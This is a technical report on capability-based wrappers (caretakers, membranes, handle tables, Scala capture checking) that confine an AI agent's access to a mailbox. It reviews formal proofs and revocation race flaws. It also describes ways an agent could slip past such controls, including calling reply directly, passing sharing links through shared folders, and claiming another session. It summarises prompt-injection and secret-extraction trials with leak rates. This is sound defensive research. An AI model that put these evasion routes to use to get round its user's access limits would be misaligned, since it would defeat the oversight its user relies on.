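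If the engine trusted the proxy, no program could rely on a frozen property. A program might read a recipient's address, approve it, and read it again when sending the message, assuming that a frozen value cannot have changed. An untrustworthy proxy could return a different address the second time. *Trustworthy Proxies* (Van Cutsem and Miller, 2013) presents an interface that lets a proxy imitate an object with such guarantees while the language continues to enforce them. This design became the basis of the proxies in ECMAScript 6, the 2015 edition of the JavaScript standard.

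A membrane gets around the check by giving the proxy an empty dummy object as its target and keeping the reference to the real message in the handler. When the harness asks for the frozen `attachment` property, the handler first defines a frozen `attachment` on the dummy, with the forwarder as its value, and then returns the forwarder. The engine compares the returned value with the dummy's property, and they match. The harness sees a constant property because the table supplies the same forwarder on every read. If the membrane made a new forwarder each time, the second read would fail the check.

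Leaving out the stand-in makes a membrane unreliable, but it doesn't let references leak. In October 2012, David Bruant asked on the JavaScript standards list whether an object's prototype could leak through a membrane. Van Cutsem replied in *Membranes, unmediated access to objects through Object.getPrototypeOf* (2012) that a simple membrane would fail the engine's checks before it leaked a reference. He tried it, and the program threw an error as he expected.

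Van Cutsem's test, *membranes and getPrototypeOf* (2012), also shows how small a JavaScript membrane can be. The membrane passes primitive values through, keeps a table of wrappers and has one `revoked` variable. Its handler is itself a proxy, so Van Cutsem can catch every operation with a single function instead of writing a separate trap for each.

Such short cuts fail with frozen objects. Alexander Vincent, who wrote the JavaScript library es-membrane, ran into the problem in 2017 and asked the standards list for advice in the thread *Help wanted* (Vincent, 2017). Jason Orendorff replied that Vincent would need a third object for every proxy and would have to write all the handler functions himself, because none of the defaults works correctly any more.

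### Working implementations

*The concepts driving a membrane*, the npm documentation for Vincent's library, describes a membrane as a collection of object graphs with rules for creating proxies within them. Each object in one graph corresponds to exactly one proxy in another. A collection can have more than two graphs, so a single membrane could stand between Alice's mailbox and several agents, each with its own set of proxies. According to Yang, Mozilla also uses membranes in Firefox to control access between objects from different websites.

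Cap'n Proto's membrane works across process boundaries, which suits a mailbox on a mail company's servers. The system runs the policy's `inboundCall` function for each call that enters the membrane and its `outboundCall` function for each call that leaves. Either function can let the call proceed, throw an exception to refuse it, or return another object to handle it. If the call proceeds, the system automatically wraps the capabilities in its parameters and results.

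Mistakes are easiest to make when redirecting a call. The policy function receives the real target so that it can build a modified version. If the programmer returns the target itself, the call goes straight to it, and any capabilities the two sides exchange in that call escape the membrane. A replacement object counts as outside the membrane, so the programmer has to wrap anything from inside that it returns. Sandstorm Development Group warns about both points and provides functions that copy a message across the membrane and wrap the capabilities in it.

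Revocation in Cap'n Proto has also been less immediate than the pseudocode's single assignment suggests. Reeve (2023) reported that his program crashed intermittently because calls that had started before the revocation went on to use resources the program had already destroyed. Cap'n Proto's maintainer confirmed that revocation was asynchronous, with no guarantee of when it would take effect.

### Rules at the boundary

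Because every call between the two sides goes through a forwarder, the forwarder can check more than the switch. One extra line in `makeMembrane`, after the test for revocation, applies a rule to every call from outside:

```js
if (there === outward && !allowed(value, verb)) throw new Error("not allowed");
```

The simplest useful rule allows only a list of operations that read, such as `search`, `at`, `text`, `attachment` and `folder`. This makes everything the agent can reach read-only, however many steps away it is. By contrast, a read-only facet covers only the object it stands for, so the messages it returns can still have a working `reply`. The programmer has to choose the list carefully, since `createLink` might look harmless if it leaves the file unchanged, and an operation called `text` might mark a message as read.

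A deep read-only rule would still let Alice's agent read her entire mailbox, and would stop it from replying to anyone. A rule for the meeting has to take account of which object the agent is calling:

```js
let sent = 0;
function allowed(object, verb) {
  if (object === mailbox) return verb === "search";
  if (Array.isArray(object)) return verb === "at";
  if (isMessage(object) && object.thread === "meeting") {
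    if (verb === "reply") return ++sent <= 10;
    return verb === "text" || verb === "attachment";
  }
  if (isAttachment(object)) return verb === "text";
  return false;
}
```

This fixes the thread facet, where the harness could evade the reply limit by calling `msg.reply` directly. Every reply now goes through one function and adds to one count, whichever message object it starts from. A search may still return messages from other threads, but the harness can do nothing with them. The last line rejects everything else, including folders and any kind of object the mail service adds later. Alice no longer has to remember to wrap each object, but somebody still has to know what the objects are and which operations the job requires.

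Cap'n Proto's policy functions can apply some of these rules directly. They receive the interface number, the method number and the target, but not the arguments. A policy can therefore refuse every `reply`, but to refuse replies to particular addresses it has to redirect the call to an object that reads the arguments. Sandstorm Development Group also strongly recommends treating calls in both directions alike, because a call may return a promise, a placeholder for a result that isn't ready yet. If the result is an object on the caller's own side, calls made before the promise resolves cross the membrane twice, and calls made afterward don't cross it at all. A rule that applies in only one direction could then treat the same call differently depending on when it was made.

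A membrane can also change what passes through it. Alice might want the agent to see the meeting thread with the telephone numbers removed. That works well enough for reading, but it is dangerous if the agent can write. If the agent opens a draft with the numbers removed, corrects a spelling mistake and saves it, the saved version will have no telephone numbers. The membrane records which original object each forwarder stands for, so it can swap the original back in when the agent returns a forwarder. It has no such record for text and can't restore the numbers, so refusing an operation is safer than altering its result.

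Logging doesn't have that problem, because it doesn't change the values. The 2012 paper by Van Cutsem and Miller includes a small proxy that records every property a program sets on one object. A membrane can do the same for every object the agent reaches. The Haskell version of Cap'n Proto (*Capnp.Rpc.Membrane* on Hackage) gives its policy function each call's direction, interface, method and target, which is a reasonable start for a log entry. Alice would see that the agent had called `createLink` on the contract, whereas a caretaker's log would show only the search that led to the contract. As with a caretaker, though, the log shows which grant was used but not which program used it.

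### What a membrane costs

Each object that crosses needs a forwarder and an entry in both tables, and in JavaScript it usually needs a stand-in as well. A contributor to the standards discussion *On notification proxies* objected to an alternative design because it would have required a stand-in for every wrapper, doubling the number of objects a program allocates. If the agent goes through a thousand messages one at a time, the membrane makes a thousand forwarders, a thousand stand-ins and two thousand table entries.

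The tables hold their keys weakly, so an entry alone doesn't keep an object in memory. Once neither side is using an object or its forwarder, the system can reclaim both. But a forwarder holds a reference to its target, so Alice's object stays in memory as long as the harness keeps the forwarder. In the pseudocode, this is true even after she revokes the grant. A better revoker would also discard the tables and the references to the targets. This would save memory and, as with a caretaker whose target is null, leave no path from the harness to the mailbox.

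Every call through the membrane has to check the switch and the rule, and look up each object among the arguments and results in a table. Van Cutsem and Miller designed proxies so that interception doesn't slow down ordinary objects, and calls that stay on one side of a membrane run at normal speed. An agent that makes one tool call every few seconds is unlikely to notice the difference. A program that reads a million small properties through the membrane probably will, and would do better with a single call that returns them all as text.

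Comparisons between objects can also go wrong, because in JavaScript a proxy and its target are different objects. `msg === message` is therefore false for a program that has both. Code on one side of a membrane normally has only its own version of each object, and the tables keep those versions consistent. Comparisons can fail when direct references and forwarders mix, for instance because the harness already had a reference to the contract before Alice set up the membrane. Software contract systems routinely mix them, since they wrap some references to an object within a program and leave others alone. Keil and colleagues (2015), in *Transparent Object Proxies for JavaScript*, showed that this interferes with realistic programs, and argued for transparent proxies, which count as equal to their targets. They modified a JavaScript engine to support transparent proxies and found no statistically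 significant effect on its benchmark performance.

Some objects are hard to wrap because they keep private data that only their own methods can find. In JavaScript, for example, if a program wraps a date in a single proxy and calls `getTime` on the proxy, the method can't find the date's private data there and throws an error. The same problem can occur with programmers' own classes if they store private data in a table keyed by the object.

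A complete membrane avoids much of this trouble. In the mailing-list thread *Aren’t membranes incompatible with private data via WeakMaps?*, Miller says the two are compatible because the class, its instances and the tables of private data are all on the same side of the membrane. When the harness calls a method, the membrane turns the forwarder back into the real object before the method runs, so the lookup succeeds. The call still fails if the harness applies its own copy of a built-in method to the forwarder, because that call never crosses the membrane.

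The standards committee considered changing the language so that built-in methods would accept proxies. Van Cutsem (2013) summarised one proposal in the discussion *Private symbols auto-unwrapping proxies*. Private data would be stored under a special key, and looking up that key on a proxy would reach the target directly without running any trap. This would help built-in date methods work through proxies, but it would weaken a membrane, because if both sides had the key, one could store an object under it and the other could retrieve that object with no forwarder in between.

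### Text that carries access

The last row of the mailbox table shows the membrane's most important limit. The membrane doesn't wrap strings, so the sharing link, which is a string, still opens the contract after four o'clock.

Alice's mailbox is full of such strings. A message may contain a password-reset link, a door code or the key to a company's cloud account, and any of these could give the agent access that Alice never granted. The membrane can't reliably recognize these strings by their form. The string `x7Qp-22` could be a password or a part number, depending on whether some service accepts it, and that service may have no connection to the mailbox.

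Alice can prevent some of these leaks. The meeting rule already blocks `createLink`. If the agent needs to share the contract, the mail service could offer `file.shareWith(participant)`, which gives access to a named person and returns nothing, so no link reaches the harness. The service must check the identity of anyone who opens the file. Otherwise, the participant will receive a link that anyone can use. If the service does issue a link, it can make the link expire or provide an operation to cancel it. Alice must use that operation separately, because revoking the membrane doesn't trigger it.

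None of this protects access codes in the messages themselves, which the agent may have to read to do its job. Revoking access to the list of results at four o'clock doesn't erase what the harness copied from it at two, and a language model takes in everything it reads as text.

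## What has been proved about these wrappers, and the flaws found

A proof about a caretaker has to cover every program that might receive the forwarder, including hostile ones that nobody has written yet, whereas tests cover only the programs that somebody thought to try. The usual goal is robust safety, which means that trusted code keeps its invariants whatever untrusted code does with the references it receives. An invariant is a condition that holds throughout a run, which for Alice's meeting might be that the agent has sent at most ten replies, all in one thread.

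Robust safety comes from research on cryptographic protocols, where an attacker may send any message it can construct. Swasey, Garg and Dreyer (2017) applied it to wrappers in *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns*. They developed a logic called OCPL, used it to specify the caretaker, the membrane and a third pattern called sealing, and checked all their proofs with Coq, a program that verifies each step.

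### Values that are safe to hand out

OCPL applies to programs in HLA, a small language with functions, mutable memory cells and concurrent threads. Trusted code states its invariants as assertions, such as `assert(sent <= 10)`. If an assertion is false, the machine permanently sets a flag to "Fail" and the program continues. Swasey and colleagues use a flag because untrusted code may crash through its own mistakes without breaking any invariant.

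Their main theorem is that if trusted code hands out only "low" (low-integrity) values, its assertions never fail, whatever untrusted program it runs inside. The untrusted program can't contain assertions, since it could fail one on purpose. It also can't contain the address of a memory cell, because programmers have no way to write one in HLA.

A low value is one from which no program can extract a direct reference to the trusted code's private memory. The definition goes by cases:

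- Numbers and true-or-false values are always low.
- A pair is low if both of its parts are.
- A memory cell is low if it only ever holds low values. Untrusted code may read and change it freely.
- A function is low if, given any low argument, it causes no assertion to fail and returns only low values, if it returns at all.

The last case looks circular because the argument may itself be a function. OCPL avoids the circularity by counting steps of computation, so whether a value is low for a given number of steps depends only on what happens in fewer steps.

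This definition would have exposed the fault in Alice's first thread facet, which was not low because the messages it returned led back to the rest of the mailbox. The repaired facet, which returned only text, would have passed. It would have passed even if one of the messages contained a door code, since plain data is always low. The theorem guarantees the trusted code's invariants but not secrecy.

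Other research uses the same idea. *Cerisier* (2026) proves a version for a processor with capabilities built into its hardware. The processor executes safely if all its registers hold values that are safe to share. In *Reasoning about External Calls* (2025), Drossopoulou, Mackay and colleagues developed a logic for trusted code that has to call untrusted code, and checked the proofs of their main example by machine. Swasey and colleagues concede that Coq proofs are often tedious to write by hand. *Robust Safety for Move* (2021) relies on automatic tools for the programming language Move. One tool checks that the invariants hold whenever trusted code hands control back to the attacker, and another checks that the code doesn't leak the data those invariants describe.

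### What the caretaker and membrane specifications promise

The caretaker in HLA has a switch and a lock, and can wrap any number of functions. The programmer chooses a condition that must hold whenever untrusted code has access, and the specification then works like a contract:

1. To wrap a function, the programmer proves that it keeps the condition true and returns a low value whenever untrusted code calls it with a low argument.
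2. In return, the wrapped function is itself low, so the programmer can hand it out.
3. To enable the caretaker, trusted code must first make the condition true.
4. Once it has disabled the caretaker, trusted code may break the condition, as long as it restores it before enabling the caretaker again.

In one example, untrusted code may read and write a memory cell that should hold only even numbers. Trusted code disables the caretaker, writes 1, writes 0 and enables the caretaker again. Swasey and colleagues prove that untrusted code never reads the 1, even if it's running at the same time on another thread.

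A wrapped function holds the lock while it checks the switch and throughout the call that follows. Disabling the caretaker requires the same lock, so no call is still running when `disable` finishes. But a slow call delays revocation, and a call that never ends prevents it. The specification describes what is true after `disable` returns but doesn't guarantee that it will return.

The specification also leaves open what happens to Bob's calls while access is disabled. Swasey and colleagues give a second implementation that has only the lock, which Alice takes to disable access and releases to enable it. While she holds the lock, Bob's calls wait instead of failing. Both versions meet the specification, but an agent's harness would need to handle them differently, since a tool call could hang forever with the second version.

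Like the JavaScript membrane, the HLA membrane leaves plain data unchanged and wraps functions in both directions. It also converts pairs part by part. The programmer supplies two functions, one for each direction, that decide what happens to memory cells. The proof shows that if these two functions are correct, the membrane correctly converts every value, however deeply functions and pairs are nested. Swasey and colleagues use it to build a membrane like the one in Google's Caja, a system for running untrusted JavaScript. This membrane gives untrusted code a shadow copy of each private cell, and trusted code decides which changes to copy back.

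This membrane has no revoker, so the proof doesn't show that Alice can cut off everything at once. It also doesn't show that a cell gets the same shadow each time it crosses, although JavaScript membranes need that kind of consistency to handle frozen properties. Firefox's membranes are much more complicated, and Swasey and colleagues left them for later work.

In the sealing pattern, a sealer puts a value in an opaque box that only the matching unsealer can open, so Alice can send a reference through a courier who can't use it. In James Morris's original design from 1973, a box is a function. Swasey and colleagues found that an attacker holding two such boxes can build a third that alternates between their contents. Suppose the boxes contain the intervals 5 to 9 and 1 to 2. A program that opens the third box once for the lower end and again for the upper end may get 5 and 2, an interval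 that runs backwards. The program can avoid this by opening the box once and working from a copy, just as a facet should copy an argument before checking it.

### Revocation when everything runs at once

*Analysing Object-Capability Security* (Murray, 2008) models each object in these patterns as a process that exchanges messages with others, using a notation called CSP. A program called FDR then searches every sequence of messages that a small system could produce for one that breaks the security rule. Untrusted objects in these models can send any reference they hold to any object they can reach.

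Murray introduces the problem with an architect who shares a blueprint file with a builder. She puts a read-only forwarder in front of the file and a revocable forwarder in front of that, so the builder can't change the file and she can end his access. Murray then checks a harder pattern, a membrane whose forwarders all rely on one switch. He models it for a single-threaded language, where only one object is active at a time, and for an operating system, where all the objects run at once.

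In both settings, the membrane kept the two sides from getting direct references to each other. Revocation worked in the single-threaded language but failed in the operating system. With the names changed to match this report, FDR found this sequence:

1. Bob calls the forwarder.
2. The forwarder reads the switch, which is on.
3. Alice calls the revoker, which turns the switch off and confirms that it has done so.
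4. The forwarder, still acting on what it read in step 2, passes Bob's call to Carol.

Programmers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use flaw. Alice has had confirmation that Bob's access is over, and his call still goes through.

These small models had a fixed number of objects. Murray (2010), in *Analysing the Security Properties of Object-Capability Patterns*, extended the results to systems of any size, using a technique that his supervisor, Gavin Lowe, devised for the concurrent case. The argument relies on the objects treating most references alike. Any violation in a large system would then also appear in one small enough for FDR to check completely. Full revocation still held in the single-threaded setting. In the concurrent setting, Murray could prove only that each forwarder passes on at most one call after the switch is turned off.

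Even one late call could do harm, for example by sending an email. The limit of one late call applies to each forwarder, so a membrane with a thousand forwarders could let through a thousand. The limit also depends on each forwarder finishing one call before it accepts another, as Murray's do. A JavaScript forwarder that waits for a reply from another machine can accept more calls in the meantime, and each of them may already have passed the check by the time access is revoked.

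### The repair, and what it leaves open

Stefan and Mitchell (2011), in *Analysing Object-Capability Patterns With Murϕ*, rebuilt the analysis with another model checker to check Murray's findings and look for repairs. Their model of a single language allowed only one message in transit at a time, while their model of a distributed system allowed several. They found no flaw in the basic membrane in either model, or in the revocable forwarder in the single-language model. In the distributed model, the revocable forwarder had the race that Murray had found.

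The cause is that the switch and the forwarder are separate objects. In JavaScript, the faulty version would look like this:

```js
async send(verb, ...args) {
  const enabled = await slot.isEnabled();  // a message to another process
  // Alice can revoke here, and the next line won't notice
  if (!enabled) throw new Error("revoked");
  return target[verb](...args);
}
```

Stefan and Mitchell's repair moves the switch into the object that makes the call, which they name a forwarding gate. Bob gets a small forwarder that can only send his calls through the gate, and Alice keeps access to the switch. The gate handles one message at a time, so no other message can come between the check and the call. The model checker explored 13,720,000 states of this version and found no violation. This is good evidence for the repair, though the model contained only a few objects, none of which could create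 new ones. Stefan and Mitchell also reproduced the original attack in the language E, with the target, the switch and the forwarder in three separate processes.

The `makeCaretaker` function from earlier in this report avoids this flaw because its check and its call are in one function, and JavaScript doesn't run other code between them. Adding an `await` between the two lines, perhaps to write a log entry first, would bring the flaw back.

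The repair doesn't help if Alice's message to the gate arrives late. Bob might flood the network to delay it, and the gate keeps forwarding his calls until it arrives. Stefan and Mitchell suggest making Alice and the gate a single object, so that there is no message to delay. All of Bob's calls would then have to go through Alice's own program, which is awkward if that program runs on her phone. Their rule also concerns when the gate sends a call, not when the call arrives. If Carol is on another machine, a call sent just before the revocation can reach her just after it.

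Sealing failed in the distributed setting too. The unsealer clears a shared storage slot, tells the box to put its contents there, and then reads the slot. If the courier activates the real box while someone else is unsealing a fake one, the unsealer gives that person the real contents, even though they never had the real box. In Stefan and Mitchell's repair, the box also stores a reference to itself in the slot, so the unsealer can check which box the contents came from.

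### When the untrusted party is a language model

Robust safety holds for every untrusted program, whatever its reason for making a call. This includes a language model that follows instructions a stranger planted in an email, so Alice doesn't need to estimate how often that will happen. She still has to choose the right invariants, because a rule that allows up to ten replies in the meeting thread would also allow ten insulting ones.

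The proofs also depend on conditions that a model and its harness may not meet. One is that references can't be forged. If the harness accepts file paths or web addresses, as `cp` does with file names, the model can name things that nobody granted. The harness can prevent this by giving the model opaque names, called handles, and looking them up in a table that contains only the forwarders for the current grant. A made-up handle then either matches nothing in the table or matches something the agent may already use. The harness must also be either part of the trusted code, which somebody must prove correct, or cut off from everything except the forwarders. An ordinary harness that runs with all of Alice's privileges meets neither requirement.

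Handles don't help with strings that already work as capabilities. Stefan and Mitchell demonstrated this with Tahoe-LAFS, a file system in which anyone who knows the right string can use a file or directory. Its designers intended read-only access to a directory to give only read-only access to everything inside it. But someone with full access can save the full-access string in a file in that directory, and a reader who copies the string can then change the directory. Stefan and Mitchell confirmed the attack on the project's public test system. They explain that Tahoe-LAFS can't have a membrane because it can't distinguish capabilities from data. The links and codes in Alice's messages create the same problem when an agent is only meant to read the messages.

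The proofs also assume, as Miller's claim about membranes did, that the two sides have no other connection. Agents often share folders, notes and websites. Plain text in a shared folder does no harm if the only references are handles, because a handle from one agent's table is meaningless in another's. A sharing link, however, works for any agent that reads it, so agents can bypass the membrane by passing links through the folder.

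The correctness of the wrapper's code doesn't depend on the model. But the OCPL proofs are about particular programs in HLA, and a JavaScript version can contain mistakes that they don't cover, as Miller's published caretaker did. Some recent work includes more of the trusted code in the proof. *Griotte* (2026) verifies its switcher, the code that passes control between separated parts of a program, whereas an earlier logic for hypervisors assumed that the equivalent layer worked. Even perfect code can enforce only rules that a program can test, so it can count replies but can't prove that Alice would have wanted to send them.

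The concurrent results apply to Alice, rather than Murray's single-threaded case, where revocation works fully. Even if her agent makes one tool call at a time, she revokes access from outside its loop, possibly while a call is on its way to the mail company's servers. Some harnesses also run several tool calls at once. Her mail service should check the grant in the same step that carries out the operation, because a check in the harness can be out of date by the time the request arrives.

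## Putting a wrapper between an AI agent and its tools

A language model takes in and produces text, so Alice cannot hand it a forwarder. Software on her side has to turn the model's text into calls on real objects. The harness can do this with a table of handles, as the previous section suggested, or the model can write a short program that runs in a capability-safe language with the forwarders as its variables. In both cases the membrane sits between the model and the mailbox, and it is useless if the agent also has a tool that bypasses it.

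### A table of handles

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in 2024. A tool server sends the harness a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The harness shows the list to the model and passes the model's calls on to the server. Calls and results are encoded as JSON, a text format that has strings, numbers and lists but no references.

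The server can add references by keeping a table. In this sketch, `box` is the forwarder to Alice's mailbox that `makeMembrane` returned:

```js
function makeToolSession(box) {
  const objects = new Map();  // handle    -> forwarder
  const handles = new Map();  // forwarder -> handle

  function toModel(value) {
    if (isData(value)) return value;
    if (!handles.has(value)) {
      const handle = "h" + (handles.size + 1);
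      handles.set(value, handle);
      objects.set(handle, value);
    }
    return { handle: handles.get(value) };
  }

  function lookUp(handle) {
    if (!objects.has(handle)) throw new Error("unknown handle");
    return objects.get(handle);
  }

  return {
    start: toModel(box),
    call(handle, verb, args) {
      const passed = args.map(a => isData(a) ? a : lookUp(a.handle));
      return toModel(lookUp(handle)[verb](...passed));
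    }
  };
}
```

The model uses `{"handle": "h2"}` to refer to an object and a plain string for text, so a reply consisting of the characters `h2` is still read as text.

### The mailbox as a tool server

A model works better with a few named tools than with one general `call`. For the meeting, the server might offer these:

| Tool | The model supplies | The model gets back |
|---|---|---|
| `search_mail` | mailbox handle, words to look for | a handle and the opening words of each message |
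| `read_message` | message handle | the text |
| `get_attachment` | message handle | a handle |
| `read_attachment` | attachment handle | the text |
| `reply` | message handle, text | confirmation |

The afternoon then goes like this:

1. The harness tells the model that `h1` is Alice's mailbox.
2. The model calls `search_mail` with `h1` and "meeting". The server finds the forwarder for `h1` and calls `search` on it. The membrane wraps the list that comes back, and each message that the server takes out of the list. The server asks each message for its text, skips the ones where the membrane's rule refuses, and gives the rest handles, `h2` and `h3`.
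3. The model calls `get_attachment` with `h2` and receives `h4`, which stands for another forwarder under the same membrane.
4. The model searches again. The membrane supplies the same forwarder for the same message, so the message is still `h2`.
5. At four o'clock Alice calls the revoker. All four handles are still in the table, but each leads to a forwarder that throws an error. The server passes the error on as text and can then delete the table.

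Leaving `create_link` off the list of tools only hides the operation from the model. A model that has read the name in an email can still ask for it, and the server might have a routine of that name for other customers. The membrane's rule blocks the call. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), which describes a runtime for agents that write new tools for themselves, likewise separates the actions a model can see from the operations it may carry out. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) observes that in MCP-style systems, decisions about whether to allow a call are often scattered over clients, servers, prompts, approval dialogs and logs. It proposes eight rules that a runtime should make explicit and testable, including that metadata carries no authority.

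### Links, paths and identifiers in the results

The membrane passes strings through unchanged, so the server's programmer has to decide what to do with the strings in each result. The server can replace a string with a handle, remove it, or let it through with whatever access it carries.

Handles work well for sharing links. Suppose the mail service can share the contract only by making a link, and Alice's rule permits it. The server keeps the link and gives the model the handle `h5`. The model puts `h5` where the link should go in its reply, and the server fills in the real link as it sends the message, so the participant gets the link but the model never sees it. The reply is now part of the thread, however, so the next `read_message` would return the link as text. The server therefore has to search everything it returns for links it has replaced before and put the handles back. This is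 fairly dependable because the server has the exact string to look for, but a participant's mail program may quote the link with a line break in the middle, which an exact search would miss.

A file path such as `/home/alice/contracts/draft.docx` is dangerous only when the agent has another tool that accepts paths and runs with Alice's rights. Instead of the path, the server can return the file's name for the model to read and a handle for it to use. Error messages should also leave out the path, because programs often print the full path of files they fail to open.

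The model doesn't need login cookies, upload numbers or the identifiers that a remote service gives to long-running jobs. The harness should keep these and give the model a handle when it needs to refer to a job. Zhang's runtime treats remote servers the same way. The person who installs it sets the addresses and credentials, and the model can only choose among the names that person has registered.

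A server can remove password-reset links sent by a few well-known services, but it can't recognise a door code any better than the membrane could, so it has to withhold the message's text or let the code through. Alice will probably accept that leak, and the membrane's rule at least keeps the rest of the mailbox out of the transcript.

### Whose handle it is

If the mail company runs one server with a single table for all its customers, an agent working for somebody else can write `h2` and receive Alice's message. Long random handles would be hard to guess, but anyone who saw one could use it, like a sharing link. Models copy handles into notes, logs and messages to other agents, so people and programs will see them.

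The server should instead keep a separate table for each session and look up every handle in the table of the session that received it. It has to identify the session from the authenticated connection. If it reads the session's name from an argument that the model fills in, an agent can claim to be in someone else's session. Liu's list includes a rule of this kind, called principal binding. Zhang assumes that an attacker may know every object identifier, file path and endpoint name in the system, and the runtime still refuses a call unless the calling process has a capability for the object. A handle table should meet the same standard, so that Alice can publish her agent's transcript without giving anyone access to her mail.

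Separate tables create a smaller problem when an agent resumes old work. Its transcript may mention `h2` from Monday, but Tuesday's new table may have assigned `h2` to a different message. If so, the agent could send a confirmation to the wrong person. A server that never reuses handles returns an error instead.

### No membrane for MCP

Nobody appears to have published a membrane for MCP or any other agent-tool protocol, though this is hard to confirm because software that sits between a harness and its tool servers goes by many names. In *Proxy Modes for Agent-Tool Protocols*, Gaikwad (2026) lists proxies, gateways and sidecars, notes that no specification defines how they must behave, and proposes a classification. The draft is one person's proposal, not an adopted standard. The proxies it classifies can check and log calls, but a membrane must also wrap every object in a result so that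 access to it can be revoked later.

JSON makes that difficult. When a mail server returns `"id": "18c2f"`, a general-purpose proxy cannot determine whether the string is a reference to a message or just a number for people to quote. Cap'n Proto's messages mark capabilities explicitly, so the Haskell version of its membrane on Hackage can wrap them wherever they occur in arguments and results, without mail-specific code. The tool server above does the same for one mailbox because its programmer knew which results were objects. A general membrane for MCP would need every tool's description to state which fields hold references, and would depend on the server to describe them correctly.

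### Programs instead of tool calls

With a handle table, an agent that wants to read twenty messages makes twenty calls, and each answer goes through the model. It can save time by writing a program:

```js
const msg = box.search("meeting").at(0);
msg.reply("Thursday at three works for everyone.");
```

In a capability-safe language, this program can use only `box` and whatever it gets from `box`. The variable's name serves as a handle, and the variables in scope serve as the table. If the model invents a name, the program fails. Messages and attachments remain objects while the program runs, so they don't need handles. But anything the program prints for the model is text again, with the same links and door codes in it.

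Endo runs programs this way in hardened JavaScript, a restricted form of the language. According to Endo's documentation, its background service keeps guest programs in separate worker processes. A guest asks for access through a public facet, and the user has to answer on a private one. In the GitHub issue *Create Endo AI Agent Capp*, the developer Kris Kowal planned an AI agent as one of these guests. It would be able to ask for capabilities, save them under names, and exchange messages with the user. Whenever the language model wrote code, the agent would show the user a request to run it. The issue is only a plan, and its sections on security considerations and testing are empty.

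The names are pet names, which a user picks for herself and which mean nothing in anyone else's list. Alice might call her mailbox `work-mail`, and an agent might call the same mailbox `inbox`. The commands in the *Endo Daemon Skill*, a set of instructions for AI agents that work on Endo, can show the host's names and each agent's names separately, so every agent has its own list.

Kowal is now technical lead on Familiar, which he describes on Hacker News as a new kind of user agent for managing the capabilities of bots and apps. In a system built on pet names, deleting the mailbox from the agent's list stops the next program the agent writes from mentioning it, but ends access only if the list held the agent's sole reference. A program that is still running may have the mailbox in a variable, `box`, and the agent may have passed it to another agent, whose list still has it. Kowal advises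 designers to assume that all the bots share every capability that any of them receives, and to build in revocability before handing anything out. Alice should therefore put a membrane behind the name and use its revoker to end the access, since deleting the name only removes it from the agent's list.

The essay *OCapN and Structural Authority in Agentic AI*, by serefayar, proposes the same division on a larger scale. Each agent would have its own vat, an isolated group of objects with its own event loop, and a network protocol that carries capabilities would connect the vats. The essay offers no implementation, and it concedes that few organisations use the protocol and that its tools are immature.

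### Capabilities that a compiler tracks

A membrane detects that a program has kept a message too long only when the program tries to use it, but a compiler can detect this before the program runs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a tool server built around Scala 3. The language's experimental capture checking records in each value's type which capabilities that value can use. The agent connects over MCP, as it would to any other server, but sends short Scala programs. The server compiles each one in a safe mode that forbids reflection, unchecked casts and other ways to bypass capability tracking, and runs only the programs that compile.

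TACIT hands out access to files, commands and websites for the length of a block of code. A mailbox in the same style might look like this:

```scala
val later = withMailbox("meeting") { box =>
  () => box.search("meeting")
}
later()
```

The block tries to return a function that would search the mailbox after the block has ended. The function's type records that it uses `box`. But `box` exists only inside the block, so the type of the block's result can't include it, and the compiler rejects the program. TACIT's file handles record the file system they came from, so an agent can't get a single file out of a block either. A mail library could do the same for messages, which would give Alice much of what a membrane provides without any forwarders.

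Alice would not get a revoker. The access ends when the block returns, which may be long after four o'clock if the program inside is waiting for a participant's answer. The scoping also doesn't prevent the agent's next program from opening a new block. Alice still needs a caretaker behind `withMailbox` to stop the agent at a time she chooses.

TACIT can also protect secrets in text, which a membrane can't. It puts the contents of protected files in a wrapper called `Classified`. A program can transform the contents only with functions that have no capabilities, so they can't write to a file or contact a website, and the result is wrapped too. When the program prints a classified value, the user's terminal shows the text, but the agent's transcript shows only asterisks. A program can also send the text to a second language model that the user trusts, and this model's answer is classified too.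 An agent can have the contract summarised this way without seeing any of the text. This works less well for the meeting thread, because the agent has to read the participants' messages to decide what to say next.

### What the Scala experiments found

Odersky and colleagues gave agents a sample software project with API keys and confidential documents in one of its folders. They combined 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections, for 120 trials, and added 11 requests in which the user asked for the secrets outright or pretended to have a right to them. They ran each trial once with the secrets classified and once with them as plain strings. The table gives the share of trials in which no secret appeared in the agent's output.

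| Model and trials | Classified | Plain strings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, injections | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, malicious requests | 100% | 81.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5, injections | 100% | 97.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5, malicious requests | 100% | 27.3% |

The results in the left-hand column are expected from the design, since the agent's side of the wrapper only ever prints asterisks, but the trials also show that these agents found no hole in the implementation. The injections were a weak test of what the types add, because Sonnet resisted all of them without help and MiniMax failed only three. The difference between the two conditions was much clearer for the malicious requests, but there were only 11.

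The agents also remained useful. Sonnet completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks when the data was classified and 83.3% when it wasn't. MiniMax completed 90.0% and 88.3%. Odersky and colleagues suspect that Sonnet did worse in the unprotected runs because it ran out of time or turns, or stopped to warn the user about an injection. They don't credit the types with the improvement.

In 1,926 trials with two other models on AgentDojo, a public set of prompt-injection tests, one attack succeeded. The attacker had planted praise for a rival hotel in some reviews. The agent booked the hotel the user wanted but quoted the reviews, and the scoring program counted the rival's name as a success for the attacker. Odersky and colleagues call the agents' usefulness on these tests comparable to that of CaMeL, an earlier defence that follows untrusted data through a custom interpreter, but this overstates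 TACIT's results in some cases. With the model o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 52.9% of the office tasks, against 81.4% for CaMeL, but with Gemini 2.5 Pro it completed 64.3% of the travel tasks, against 1.4% for CaMeL.

Agents performed about as well writing Scala as making ordinary tool calls. In simulated customer service, three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher with Scala programs. On a set of real software faults, MiniMax M2.5 fixed 41.7% with Scala and 43.3% without it. For every model, fewer than 8% of the programs in the customer-service tests needed a second attempt at compiling. The reusable part of the library is about 1,000 lines long.

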